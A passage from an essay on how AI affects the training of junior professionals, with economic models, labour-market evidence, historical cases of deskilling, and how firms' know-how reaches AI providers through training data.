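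Training her would still pay for the economy as a whole. If she produces $100,000 a year more as an expert than she would have untrained, the $240,000 cost of training her is recovered in under two and a half years. But other firms will offer her a salary close to what she is worth, and the firm that trained her must match it or lose her. Every firm would therefore rather hire an expert that another firm has trained, and if they all wait for others to do the training, there will be no new experts to hire.

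The trainee stands to gain the most, so she might pay for the training herself by accepting lower wages. Before AI, she could easily have done so. Now, even if she worked for nothing, the firm would spend $30,000 a year teaching her and get $20,000 worth of work. She would have to pay the firm $10,000 a year and cover her living expenses for three years. A bank is unlikely to lend her the money, because it can't repossess what she has learned.

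In this example, the cost of trainees also limits what a provider can charge in the long run. If the price of the AI system rose above $100,000, trainees would be cheaper and firms would go back to hiring them. But firms would wait three years for the first new experts, and they would need to have kept enough senior staff to teach them.

### Three models of when training survives

In the example, AI made only the trainee's routine work cheaper. AI can also make trained people more productive, and three recent economic models show which effect is stronger.

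*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models one senior training one junior. AI does the simplest work, so the junior has to know more before she is useful. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo says that "the currency that apprentices are using to buy knowledge is vanishing". But AI also raises what she can produce once she is fully trained, which makes training more valuable. The outcome depends on how much more a fully trained person produces than a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much, training is sure to be at least as profitable as it was before AI.

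The number comes from a model of apprenticeship that Garicano and Rayo published in 2017. The junior has no money and is free to leave, so the senior passes on know-how gradually to keep her. Let *Y* be the yearly output of a trained person, *T* the length of the training in years and *r* the yearly interest rate. In the simplest case the junior earns nothing until she finishes, but can walk out at any time *t* and live off what she knows by then. To stop her from gaining by it, the senior must hold her output at that time down to

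*y*(*t*) = *Y* · *e*^(−*r*(*T* − *t*))

The senior keeps everything the junior produces during training, which is worth *Y* · *T* · *e*^(−*rT*) in today's money, where *Y* is the junior's output at the end of training, *T* is the length of training and *r* is the interest rate. This value is largest when *T* = 1/*r*, and the junior then starts out producing *Y*/*e*, or about 37% of what she will produce at the end. At an interest rate of 20%, for instance, training takes five years.

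AI interferes with training only if it can produce more than *Y*/*e* by itself, or about 37% of what a trained worker produces. The senior must then first teach the junior enough to outperform AI, without being paid for it, and has less know-how left to sell. If a trained lawyer produces only twice as much as AI alone, training shrinks from five years to about three and a half. The senior's profit falls toward zero as AI's output approaches the trained lawyer's. Training stops before the two are equal, once the profit no longer covers the cost of taking on a junior.

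The ratio of an expert's output with AI to the AI's output alone can fall even while the expert's output rises. Suppose AI alone does $50,000 worth of legal work a year and a trained lawyer using it does $200,000 worth. The ratio is four, which is high enough to sustain training. If the next model does $100,000 worth alone and raises the lawyer's output to $220,000, the ratio drops to 2.2.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, is more concerned with whom beginners learn from. In Ide's model, each expert employs several novices, who all become as skilled as their mentor. Novices compete to work for the best experts until their pay there falls to zero, after which they can compete only by offering more labour. Ide compares this to the very long hours that junior associates accept at leading firms. When machines take over more of the routine work,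 the best experts need fewer novices, so the rest work for weaker experts. Output rises immediately, but growth slows because the next generation has had worse teachers. This can happen without any loss of entry-level jobs, so employment figures may not reveal it.

AI helps training in this model if it frees enough of the best experts' time. An expert who runs three projects with four novices each trains 12 people. If AI halves the number of novices she needs per project, she will train only six, unless she can take on more projects. With two novices on each of seven projects, she would train 14. Ide thinks the early evidence looks more like displacement, but acknowledges there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go.

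Afrouzi and colleagues model an industry in which workers learn faster the more tasks firms leave to them. Workers who have learned enough become managers, who use AI to develop new products, which create new junior tasks. If people can learn enough on the job, the industry may settle into either of two states. In one, juniors are cheap, firms leave a lot of work to them, and many become skilled managers. Cheaper AI then benefits everyone, because it helps those managers create more tasks to learn from. In the other, firms automate most junior work, and cheaper AI pushes learning towards zero.

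Firms make about the same profit in both states, so workers bear nearly all of the loss from the worse one. A trainee can't fix this by accepting lower pay, because one person's wage won't change how an industry automates. Each firm is also too small to affect how much people learn across the industry. Afrouzi and colleagues warn that a general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging the creation of new tasks as well as automation. They would tax the profits from automation and subsidise new tasks.

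All three models assume that people become experts by doing junior work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also worry about losing the supply of future experts, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". But they expect AI to provide simulated practice that helps people reach mastery faster. If it does, beginners could learn without a firm needing their work, and the trade would matter much less.

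### Surgical trainees and robots

Beginners can also lose opportunities to practice while keeping their jobs. Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes how this happens, drawing on a two-year comparison of robotic and traditional surgery at five sites and interviews at 13 leading teaching hospitals. The robots did not use AI to operate; a surgeon controlled them from a console.

In open surgery, the surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so a trainee helps from the start and takes on more of the operation as she improves. With a surgical robot, one surgeon can control all the instruments alone. The surgeon can still let the trainee take over, but the trainee is slower and more likely to make a mistake. Beane found that trainees had a far smaller part in robotic operations, and that the approved way of learning, by gradually doing more, no longer worked.

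Only a minority of the trainees became competent, and they did it by bending the rules. They specialised in robotics early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed away from the operating room, and operated close to the limits of their ability with little supervision. Some of them learned partly through rehearsal, which is mildly encouraging for simulated practice, though they still needed time on real patients.

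The trainees lost practice because their help had become optional, though the hospitals had not set out to train fewer surgeons. The same can happen in an office where a partner gets a first draft from AI in a minute instead of waiting two days for an associate's. Unlike trainee surgeons, however, office workers such as junior programmers can practise at home. Beane's study was observational and covered a single profession, so it shows how trainees can lose access to practice but not how often they do.

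### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

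Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in all other occupations rose by about 10%. This left 19% fewer young people in the exposed occupations than if employment there had grown at the same rate as in the others. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall.

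Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, as one would expect if trainees' work were no longer worth the cost of employing them. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and did not appear in the same way where people mostly work through tasks with it. Total employment at the firms still grew by about 6%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these findings as a description, not as an estimate of what AI caused.

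*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) comes closer to identifying a cause by comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't. It uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements from about 281,000 American firms. The adopters were the 10,433 firms that had advertised by March 2025 for someone to build generative AI into their operations. Junior employment moved in parallel in the two groups until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment at the adopters kept growing as before.

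Hosseini and Lichtinger found a drop of about the same size when they compared juniors with seniors inside the same firm, which suggests that the drop was not simply the result of adopters having a bad few years. Slower hiring again accounts for most of it. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, but not for senior ones. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI is taking over the routine work that juniors do in exchange for training.

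The decline began within months of ChatGPT's release, however, which is odd because few firms could have automated much by then. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for roles they expected AI to take over, which resembles the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Hosseini and Lichtinger can't test this explanation with their data, and the early decline would also fit a different cause from 2022. If firms did stop hiring because they overestimated how much AI would take over, junior hiring could recover.

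### Interest rates, remote work and education

Graduates' difficulty finding work has several possible causes. One is that the US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the timing doesn't fit the claim that AI is displacing young workers. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in AI not being blamed, but their objection is reasonable.

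Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation and others by adjusting for each occupation's characteristics. The table shows their estimates of how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind employment of the same age group in the least exposed fifth by June 2026.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
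| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The measure of sensitivity to rates is imperfect, since it comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. But the gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall, which is hard to explain if rates were the cause.

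Overhiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain by late 2022. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations below their relative level in 2018 and 2019. Leaving out technology firms, where overhiring was most notorious, changes these results little.

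Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examines 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. Jobs that AI can do are often jobs that people can do from home. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When both were included in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply, often to a size that could not be distinguished from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to the payroll data and still found an effect of AI. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used professional profiles and a coded measure of seniority, whereas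 the payroll records give people's ages.

AI and remote work overlap so much as causes that the result can depend on which one the researchers measured better, so neither analysis settles the matter. Remote work may also harm juniors by affecting the same exchange, in which a firm trains beginners in return for their work. Beginners at home are harder to teach and can't learn by watching, which raises the cost of training them, while AI lowers the value of the work they do in return.

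Adjusting for education weakens the AI explanation most, because it halves the gap. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the schooling they missed during the pandemic. But AI is good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that degrees teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. Education can't explain the whole gap, because in occupations where few people have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

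ADP's clients aren't typical of the country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in ADP's payroll data but only two in the American Community Survey, a government survey, which could be chance. The two sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where the outsourcing argument applies most directly, they nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points.

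*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) lists other studies that found little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American graduates, although unemployment figures don't count graduates who take jobs that don't train them for a profession. In Germany, Arntz and colleagues could not distinguish AI's effect on workers in their twenties from zero after allowing for remote work and the recession. Ando and colleagues studied 110 economies and found that job advertisements had fallen in occupations exposed to AI, but not significantly more for juniors than for seniors. Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, blames a labour market in which firms hire and fire few people (Fortune, 2026). Low hiring is hardest on young people because they are trying to get their first jobs.

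Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment on managers at 1,435 German firms. They asked the managers to imagine a lasting need for extra staff, telling some that the work was standardised and others that it required judgment and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, the second group was 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner. Managers may not act as they say they would in a survey, but the result supports a basic premise of the models, that juniors are replaceable because of the work they do. It also suggests that beginners would be harder to replace if firms could give them more difficult work from the start. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring of experienced people, though by less than their hiring of beginners.

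AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in exposed white-collar work, but perhaps by only half as much as the 19% figure suggests. Firms won't feel the effect on their supply of experts for years. A firm that hired fewer trainees in 2023 still has its senior staff, and therefore its outside option. It will start to run short of experts in the 2030s, but could still hire them from other firms if enough of those firms had kept training beginners.

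### Fewer students

The number of beginners can also shrink at university, before they apply for jobs. Computer science enrolment at American universities has fallen, according to figures the National Student Clearinghouse published in October 2026.

The shortage of junior programming jobs may have put students off computing degrees, but enrolment figures don't record why students chose something else. Graduate programmes also depend heavily on students from abroad, so visa policy affects their enrolment.

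The fall in enrolment can't explain the drop in hiring so far, because most of the missing students would still be at university. If students are reacting to the shortage of junior jobs, fewer of them will compete for each opening in a few years, which would help those who still chose the subject. But if firms want more beginners by then, because AI has created new junior work or has become more expensive, they will find fewer people who have studied the subject.

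## What earlier machines did to workers' skills

People feared that machines would destroy skilled trades long before AI. In 1888 the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin complained that workers had become "mere servants to some machine". Judging such a complaint requires distinguishing between the skill a task requires, the skill of a worker and the skill of a whole workforce, because a machine can lower any of these without lowering the others.

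When a factory buys a stitching machine that someone can learn to run in a week, stitching shoes there takes less skill. An old shoemaker who works there still keeps his own skill as long as he makes boots by hand in his spare time. By contrast, a pilot whose autopilot does most of the flying may lose a skill that her job still requires. A country's workforce can also become more skilled while work in its shoe factories becomes less skilled, if the shoemakers' children become clerks and engineers.

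A firm's alternative to the machine depends on whether it can still find people who can do the work without it. Neither a fall in the skill one task requires nor a rise in the skill of the whole workforce shows whether such people are available.

### Taylor's planning office and Braverman's thesis

The best-known theory of deskilling starts from Frederick Taylor, an American engineer who reorganised factories around 1900. Taylor had been a machinist and knew that machinists understood their work better than their managers did, which let them decide how fast to go. He wanted managers to study the work, write down what the workers knew, and give it back to them as instructions. His experiments on cutting metal, for example, allowed a clerk in a planning office to set the speed of a lathe with a slide rule, so the machinist no longer had to judge it.

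Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), saw Taylor's programme as the principle on which capitalist firms organise work. In his account, employers separate the planning of a job from its execution. They can then pay a craftsman's wage for only the parts of the job that need a craftsman, and workers who no longer understand the whole process find it harder to resist orders. According to *Defending Marx and Braverman*, he also argued that much white-collar work was changing in the same way as manual work.

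Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* sold more than 100,000 copies, and many readers took from it the idea that work under capitalism gets steadily simpler. Braverman called that claim too simple, according to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025). In *The Deskilling Controversy*, Attewell (1987) attacked the thesis on theoretical, empirical and methodological grounds. One weakness is that Braverman compared modern workers with the independent craftsmen of early capitalism, but most people in the nineteenth century were not craftsmen. A clerk whose grandfather dug ditches has not moved down into less skilled work.

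Other critics objected that Braverman wrote as if managers simply got their way. They argued that any explanation of how a workplace runs must include the fights between its workers and managers. Sartelli and Kabat, in *Where did Braverman go wrong?*, defend him against these critics, arguing that they kept his errors and threw out what he got right.

### Machine tools: who wrote the program

Machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts, are a good test of whether managers choose machines in order to take know-how away from workers. After the Second World War, engineers had more than one way to automate these tools. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, follows two of these methods.

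General Electric (GE) demonstrated the first method, called record-playback, in 1947. A machinist made a part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements, and the tape could then make the machine repeat them to within a thousandth of an inch. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the other method, numerical control, with money from the US Air Force. A programmer worked out the cutting tool's path from a drawing and put the instructions on punched tape, so no machinist had to make the part first.

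Record-playback captured tacit knowledge much as AI systems may now do. One of GE's engineers noted that the tape picked up adjustments a machinist made without thinking, such as compensating for wear. The engineers could also improve the recording by erasing mistakes and cutting the pauses in which the machinist measured the part or checked the blueprint.

When GE was developing record-playback, it had recently lost a big strike, in 1946, and was looking for ways to regain control of its factories. Lowell Holmes, one of the engineers, later recalled, "We didn't go tell the union about the project." Its promoters said its chief advantage was that it required less skill. Holmes's boss called it a "multiplier for the few outstanding machinists", and the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, then a GE publicist, noted that nobody would have to spend time training a new generation of machinists.

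Yet manufacturers adopted numerical control instead. Noble argues that buyers and managers rejected equally promising methods, such as record-playback, because those methods left control of production with skilled workers. Record-playback needed a good machinist for every new part, so even a handful of machinists could have held up production. Numerical control moved the planning to an office, as Taylor had wanted.

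Noble's own account contains other reasons. Any error in the pattern that the machine followed during recording was copied into every later part, and the control system added its own errors during both recording and playback. The aircraft industry wanted extreme accuracy, and many manufacturers distrusted electronics they did not understand. Money was also a factor. The military spent $62 million on developing numerical control, according to notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*. Eric Leaver, a Canadian who built a recording system in the same year as GE, had founded his company with only $10,000, and he tried punched tape but rejected it as too expensive and complex.

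Noble shows that managers wanted control and that numerical control seemed to offer it. His case that they would have chosen record-playback without that motive is weaker, because a rich customer with unusual needs was paying for numerical control. Machinists might not have gained much from record-playback anyway, since one good recording could replace many hours of skilled work.

People who knew the industry disagreed about how much control machinists lost. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a company in the field, wrote that most numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where the same experienced machinist planned the cuts and ran the machine. He had never seen a switch to numerical control succeed without such a person in charge, though he conceded that aerospace firms separated programming from cutting. James Fallows, who had reviewed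 Noble's book, replied that plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment in 1983. But Fallows doubted that automation almost inevitably deskills people, and expected Kuttner's description to become more typical as prices fell and small shops bought more of the machines.

The know-how stayed with the machinist's employer no matter who wrote the program. A firm that used record-playback would have kept the tapes in its own files, and a firm that used numerical control moved decisions from one group of its employees to another. According to the outsourcing argument, AI moves this know-how to an outside supplier, which would put the employer in the machinist's position. A manager who adopts AI to make the firm less dependent on its skilled staff may then make it dependent on a provider.

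### Hand and factory work in the nineteenth century

Noble's case can't show how common deskilling was. The best evidence on that comes from a survey that the US Department of Labor published in 1899. The department's agents compared, operation by operation, how workers made the same product by hand and in the most modern factories. The products were very specific, such as 100 pairs of medium-grade men's lace shoes in calf leather.

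Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024), in *De-skilling*, used the survey to match 4,398 operations between hand workshops and factories, and classified the workers by job title. Skilled workers accounted for 44% of the working time in an average operation in the hand workshops and 13% in the factories. When operations are weighted by how long they took, the fall is smaller, from 37% to 16%. Less skilled workers took a larger share of the work in 36% of the operations.

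Steam-powered machinery explains little of this deskilling. Factory owners chose which operations to mechanise, which could distort a simple comparison of mechanised and unmechanised operations. Atack and colleagues therefore relied on whether engineers of the time could have mechanised a given kind of operation (sewing, for example, but not overseeing). On this basis, powered machinery accounts for about 16% of the deskilling. Even in operations where the factory used no powered machine, the skilled share fell from 43% to 18%.

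The division of labour accounts for more of the deskilling. An average worker performed about half of the operations on a product in the hand workshops but only 9% in the factories. This difference accounts for about 45% of the deskilling, although Atack and colleagues don't claim that the estimate is causal. They also think the survey probably exaggerates deskilling in manufacturing as a whole, because its agents sought out the most advanced factories.

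These results support Braverman's emphasis on how managers organise work. They also suggest that AI's effect on skill will depend partly on how firms organise the work around it. One law firm might let a single lawyer take a contract from the client's first call to the signature, with AI drafting the clauses. A second firm might use the same model for drafting but have one employee check dates all day and another check names. Only the first firm's lawyer is likely to learn how to handle a contract.

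The survey records jobs, so it can't show what happened to the craftsmen. A factory could have filled its jobs with newcomers while the craftsmen kept their skills until they died.

### The whole workforce

The data support Braverman's wider claim less well. In *Technical Change and the Relative Demand for Skilled Labor*, Katz and Margo (2014) used census records to estimate the kinds of jobs Americans held between 1850 and 1910.

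| Share of workers | 1850 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturing** | | |
| White-collar | 3.1% | 11.9% |
| Skilled manual | 39.4% | 22.8% |
| Machine operators and labourers | 57.5% | 65.4% |
| **Whole economy** | | |
| White-collar | 6.9% | 19.7% |
| Skilled manual | 11.6% | 11.9% |
| Farmers and farm supervisors | 23.9% | 16.6% |
| Low-skilled, including farm labourers | 57.5% | 51.8% |

Factories lost craftsmen and gained machine operators and office staff. Across the whole economy, the share of skilled manual workers hardly changed, partly because growing cities needed builders, while the share of white-collar workers nearly tripled. White-collar pay also rose modestly relative to labourers' pay between 1820 and 1880, which suggests that demand for office workers grew faster than schools could train them.

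However, the fall in low-skilled work came entirely from farming. Excluding farm labourers, the low-skilled share rose from 29% to 38%. If farm labourers needed more skill than machine operators, the record is less encouraging than Katz and Margo believe.

In the late nineteenth century, new machines began to raise the demand for skill within manufacturing as well. Katz and Margo draw on the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, who attribute the change to electricity and to production methods that kept materials moving through the plant. Electric power eliminated many unskilled jobs hauling materials, and the new plants needed workers with more schooling. Goldin and Katz estimate that demand for skilled labour grew faster than demand for unskilled labour in every decade of the twentieth century, except possibly the 1940s.

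New kinds of work also helped. In MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, David Autor and colleagues find that new work pays a premium because it creates demand for expertise that few people have yet. The factories the US built during the Second World War, for instance, seem to have moved local workers into better-paid jobs that needed more expertise.

This is good news for workers as a group, but it helps less if a firm has lost a skill it needs. A country with plenty of clerks may still have nobody who can make a shoe by hand. If AI weakened lawyers' ability to draft contracts but created excellent new jobs elsewhere, the country could be better off overall while its law firms became dependent on their AI providers.

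### Pay depends on which tasks disappear

Automation can raise the pay of workers whose tasks it replaces. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two groups of American clerks who did a lot of routine work that computers later took over.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
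| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, the accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% and their number fell by almost a third, while the inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% and their number nearly tripled. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for the clerks. Routine bookkeeping was the easier part of an accounting clerk's job, so the clerks who remained spent more of their time solving problems. For inventory clerks, routine work such as calculating prices was the harder part, and they were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing.

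Their model assumes that a worker can do every task up to her own level of expertise and none above it, and that she must be able to do all the tasks in her job that machines don't do. Suppose a job has three tasks, with difficulties of 2, 4 and 9, an average of 5. If a machine takes over the easiest task, the average rises to 6.5, but the job still requires level 9 expertise. The workers who have it produce more, and their expertise becomes more valuable. If the machine takes over the hardest task instead, the average falls to 3. Anyone at level 4 can now do the job, and the newcomers push pay down.

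Autor and Thompson studied how automation changed 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Where it removed the less expert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment to fall relative to other occupations. Where it removed the expert tasks, pay tended to fall and employment to rise. Apart from this effect, occupations tended to shrink when the number of tasks in them fell.

Autor and Thompson scored a task's expertise from its official description, treating rare words that belong to a particular field as a sign of expertise. This measure is crude. Executives, for example, score low because their job descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. And a rise in average pay doesn't mean that every clerk got a raise, because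 some of the less expert ones left the occupation.

Autor and Thompson (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Beyond Job Displacement*. They think AI could make some elite occupations harder to enter and open others to more people. In the first case, AI takes over the routine tasks, and a firm that uses it keeps its experts for now but may struggle to train their successors. In the second, AI takes over the expert tasks, and the firm can hire more easily and at lower wages. But its staff can't do the hardest part of the work without the AI provider, which leaves the firm in a weaker position to bargain with that provider.

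### Pilots and chess players

Pay and job titles are poor measures of what people can do when the machine is off. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested this ability directly by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and handle the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised.

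The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Some lost track of where the aircraft was without a map display, or failed to recognise that an instrument had broken. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. The study was small and had no measurements from before the pilots used automation, so it can't show that their skills had declined. But if thinking skills do fade faster than hand skills, that is a concern for lawyers and analysts, whose work is nearly all thinking. It also fits the suggestion that the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study searched less carefully because they had got used to a tool that searched for them.

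Chess players improved with computers. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, according to Yao. Chess ratings predict results from the difference *d* between two players' ratings. The stronger player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A chess player who gains 11 rating points on a formerly equal opponent can expect to score 51.6% against that opponent instead of 50%. Gaining 11 points every year for five years would raise the expected score to about 58%. Most of the improvement went to lower-rated players, while ratings at world-champion level stayed flat, perhaps because champions had little to learn from the computers of the time.

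Yao points out that chess computers replaced the opponent and left the player to do her own thinking. A novice who lived far from any chess club could play whenever she liked, so she got more practice. A programmer who asks AI for working code gets less practice at writing it.

### Where skill survived

In most of these cases, workers did better when they kept doing the hard part of the job themselves. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) reaches a related conclusion with a model of tools for mental work. In the model, a tool replaces skill at carrying out a task but increases the value of noticing what could be improved, because acting on an idea becomes easier. A designer with drafting software can try many more changes in a day, so she benefits more from knowing which ones are worth trying.

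But the model takes this kind of judgment as given, so it leaves out the risk that fewer beginners will get the practice they need to develop it.

The machine alone rarely determined who did the difficult work. With numerically controlled machine tools, machinists did the planning in some workshops, while programmers did it in aerospace firms. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, describe a paper mill that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, where automation let production workers control more of the process and take over some of their managers' functions. They note that earlier research often attributed such differences to whether managers preferred to control workers or to work with them. The design of the system also matters. One decision-support tool they describe offers advice but requires the user to make the final decision, which is meant to preserve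 her skill.

Skill is also more likely to survive when someone tests it without the machine. Tournament organisers ban computers during games, so a chess player who relied on one to choose her moves in training would soon start losing. Airline pilots have to pass regular checks in a simulator. A law firm's clients don't apply this pressure, because they are paying for a sound contract and have little reason to care whether the lawyer could have written it alone.

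## How workers' and firms' know-how gets into AI models

When a law firm's staff lose a skill, it gets into an AI provider's model only if someone has recorded what the lawyers know and trained the model on the record. Providers can get such records from public text and code, experts they hire, recordings of employees at work, and customers' usage data. A firm can also train a private version of a model on its own records.

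The outsourcing argument depends mostly on usage data, because customers supply it by using the product. For business customers, however, there is less evidence that providers train on usage data than on other kinds of data.

### Public text and code

A language model gets most of its general knowledge from text. In training, it predicts the next token of a document, and each error slightly changes its weights. Predicting the next line of a court judgment or a computer program takes some grasp of law or programming, so the model gradually acquires both. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists public internet material and data from partnerships among the company's sources of training data.

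Most people who wrote the public text used to train AI models get nothing for it, and whether American law entitles them to anything is unsettled. According to The Rio Times (November 2026), two California judges ruled in June 2025 that AI companies' training was fair use, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated books.

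Public text consists of what people chose to write down, so it contains little tacit knowledge. Programming is a partial exception, because developers often publish each change they make to a program along with their colleagues' objections, which is close to a record of expert judgment. But law firms keep their annotated drafts private, so a provider that wants to teach a model how good lawyers revise a contract has to find the material elsewhere.

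### Experts who sell what they know

AI firms can pay experts for their know-how. A contract lawyer might write a task (find the risks in this lease), a good answer to it, and a grading rule that awards points for each risk found. The model can learn by imitating the answer. It can also learn by trial and error, using the grading rule to score its attempts. Suppose it makes four attempts, which score 2, 5, 5 and 8 out of 10. One common training method compares each score with the average, which is 5. It makes the attempt that scored 8 more likely, makes the attempt that scored 2 less likely, and leaves the other two alone.

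Grading rules are useful for capturing tacit knowledge because experts can often recognise good work without being able to explain how to produce it. The same rule can also be used to grade thousands of attempts, long after the expert who wrote it has been paid.

Senior professionals act rationally when they turn their experience into training data, but they are also helping to train their replacements. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". Suppose 500 lawyers know how to structure a certain kind of tax deal and an AI provider needs five of them. A lawyer who refuses loses the fee and doesn't keep the know-how out of the model, because the provider will find someone else. All 500 then compete with the model, though only five were paid. This is a theory, and Catalini and colleagues don't measure how much know-how has moved this way.

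An AI provider that keeps its promise not to train on a law firm's documents can still hire the firm's former lawyers to help train its models. Those lawyers must keep clients' secrets but are generally free to sell their skill. A firm could therefore lose its advantage to a model even if it had never bought any AI.

### Recordings of employees

A recording of an employee's screen shows each situation she faced and what she did next. For example, she opens an invoice, compares it with the order and queries one of the charges. A model trained on many such recordings learns to predict the action from the situation. The employee doesn't have to explain anything, so the method can capture tacit knowledge, much as General Electric's tapes captured a machinist's movements in 1947.

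The Information reports that Microsoft, Meta and xAI get AI training data from their own employees. Technology companies employ accountants, recruiters and salespeople as well as programmers, so they could teach a model a lot of ordinary office work without using customers' data.

Other employers can also use AI to extract know-how from records of their employees' work, on a smaller scale. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites the study of call-centre agents by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond as an example, with transcripts among the records used. When an AI assistant passes the best agents' habits on to novices, the employer gains and the best agents lose some of what set them apart. Employees usually get only their wages for this, because the employer controls the records. The know-how stays inside the firm unless it shares those records with an AI provider.

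### Arrow's paradox and Nadella's reversal

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. Suppose a chemist has found a way to halve the time a factory's paint takes to dry. The factory's owner won't pay until he knows the method works, but once she has explained it, he can use it for free. In Arrow's words, quoted by PPC Land, "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information". A patent solves part of the problem, because the chemist can then describe her method and still charge for its use.

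On 12 July 2026, Nadella published an essay on X, "The Reverse Information Paradox", in which he argues that the risk falls on the buyer instead. A firm that wants good results from a model has to tell it how the firm works, so he writes that "the buyer risks giving away knowledge, just in order to use what they bought." Customers therefore give up know-how as well as money.

He worries less about the documents a firm uploads than about what he calls "exhaust": the prompts people write, the tools AI agents use and especially the corrections people make. According to ITPro's *A company should be able to use a model*, he describes this as knowledge that "a competitor could never buy" and that leaks almost unnoticed.

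If an insurance adjuster cuts an AI system's proposed payout from $4,000 to $2,900, training on the draft and the correction together can make the model more likely to give answers like the correction. One such pair changes the model very little, so a provider would need tens of thousands of them from many adjusters.

Nadella's parallel with Arrow fails in an important way, because a provider can delete a prompt after answering it, while the factory owner can't unlearn the chemist's method. Using a model doesn't normally change its weights, so the provider learns nothing lasting unless it keeps the data and then trains on it or studies it. A contract can forbid this, and firms have long shared secrets with their lawyers and auditors on similar terms.

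The customer can't see what goes into the next model, so it can't easily check that the provider keeps its word. It could plant a distinctive false fact in its prompts and test whether later models repeat it. This would catch a model that had memorised text, but could easily miss one that had learned an adjuster's judgment.

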